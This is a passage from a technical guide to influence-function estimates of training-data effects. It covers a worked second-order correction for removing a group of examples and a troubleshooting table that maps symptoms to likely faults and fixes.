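$$H_U=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}H_U=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.4&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $p=\tfrac12$, the estimate becomes

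$$\Delta\theta\approx2\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.4&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\-0.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-0.32\end{pmatrix}.$$

The predicted fall is now 0.32, much closer to 0.4. The correction also gives exactly the right intercept, which doesn't change when we remove this pair.

In logistic regression on handwritten digits, Basu and colleagues removed half the training data and found that adding the second-order term improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55%. This term assumes that the third derivatives of the loss are small. For single examples, the term matters little because it shrinks as $1/N^2$, but for a group it grows with the square of the group's share of the data. In deep networks, neither the sum of individual influences nor the second-order version gave good estimates across different groups. The safest check for these networks is to retrain without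 the whole group.

### From symptom to likely fault

Each of these failures leaves a fairly recognisable trace. The pairings below are starting points, since two faults can produce the same symptom.

| Symptom | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The same documents top every query | Training gradient: a few very long gradients dominate | Divide by the square root of self-influence, then retrain without some of these documents to see whether their effects were real |
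| Every sign is reversed | Query gradient: a loss in place of a log-probability, or a missing minus sign | Check that each example's influence on its own loss is negative |
| Signs are right, but all sizes are off by one factor | Scale: the factor of $N$, or too much damping | Convert the units, then compare with a few measured effects |
| Signs are right, but removal effects are too small for unusual examples | Parameter response: leverage | Take a Newton step or rescale by $1-h$ |
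| The predicted loss is negative or the probability exceeds 1 | Observable: too curved for a straight line | Predict the log-odds and convert, or put the predicted parameters into the true observable |
| Confident answers get tiny scores from every document | Query gradient: saturation | Use the log-odds |
| Short texts crowd the top of the list | Training gradient: an average over tokens, or division by length | Sum over tokens |
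| Top documents share the topic but not the behaviour | Observable: too broad | Subtract a matched text |
| Rankings change with the damping | Curvature matrix: poor estimates in flat directions | Compare several values of $\lambda$, and test the documents that move most |
| One small step matches, but retraining doesn't | Parameter response, or a retraining run that measures something else | Add a control run on the full data, and try a 1% change in weight before a full deletion |
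| Scores or measured effects change with the seed | Noise larger than the effect | Average over runs, or fix the seed and ask about one model |
| Single removals match, but groups don't | Additivity: examples that overlap or interact | Add the second-order term, or retrain without the group |
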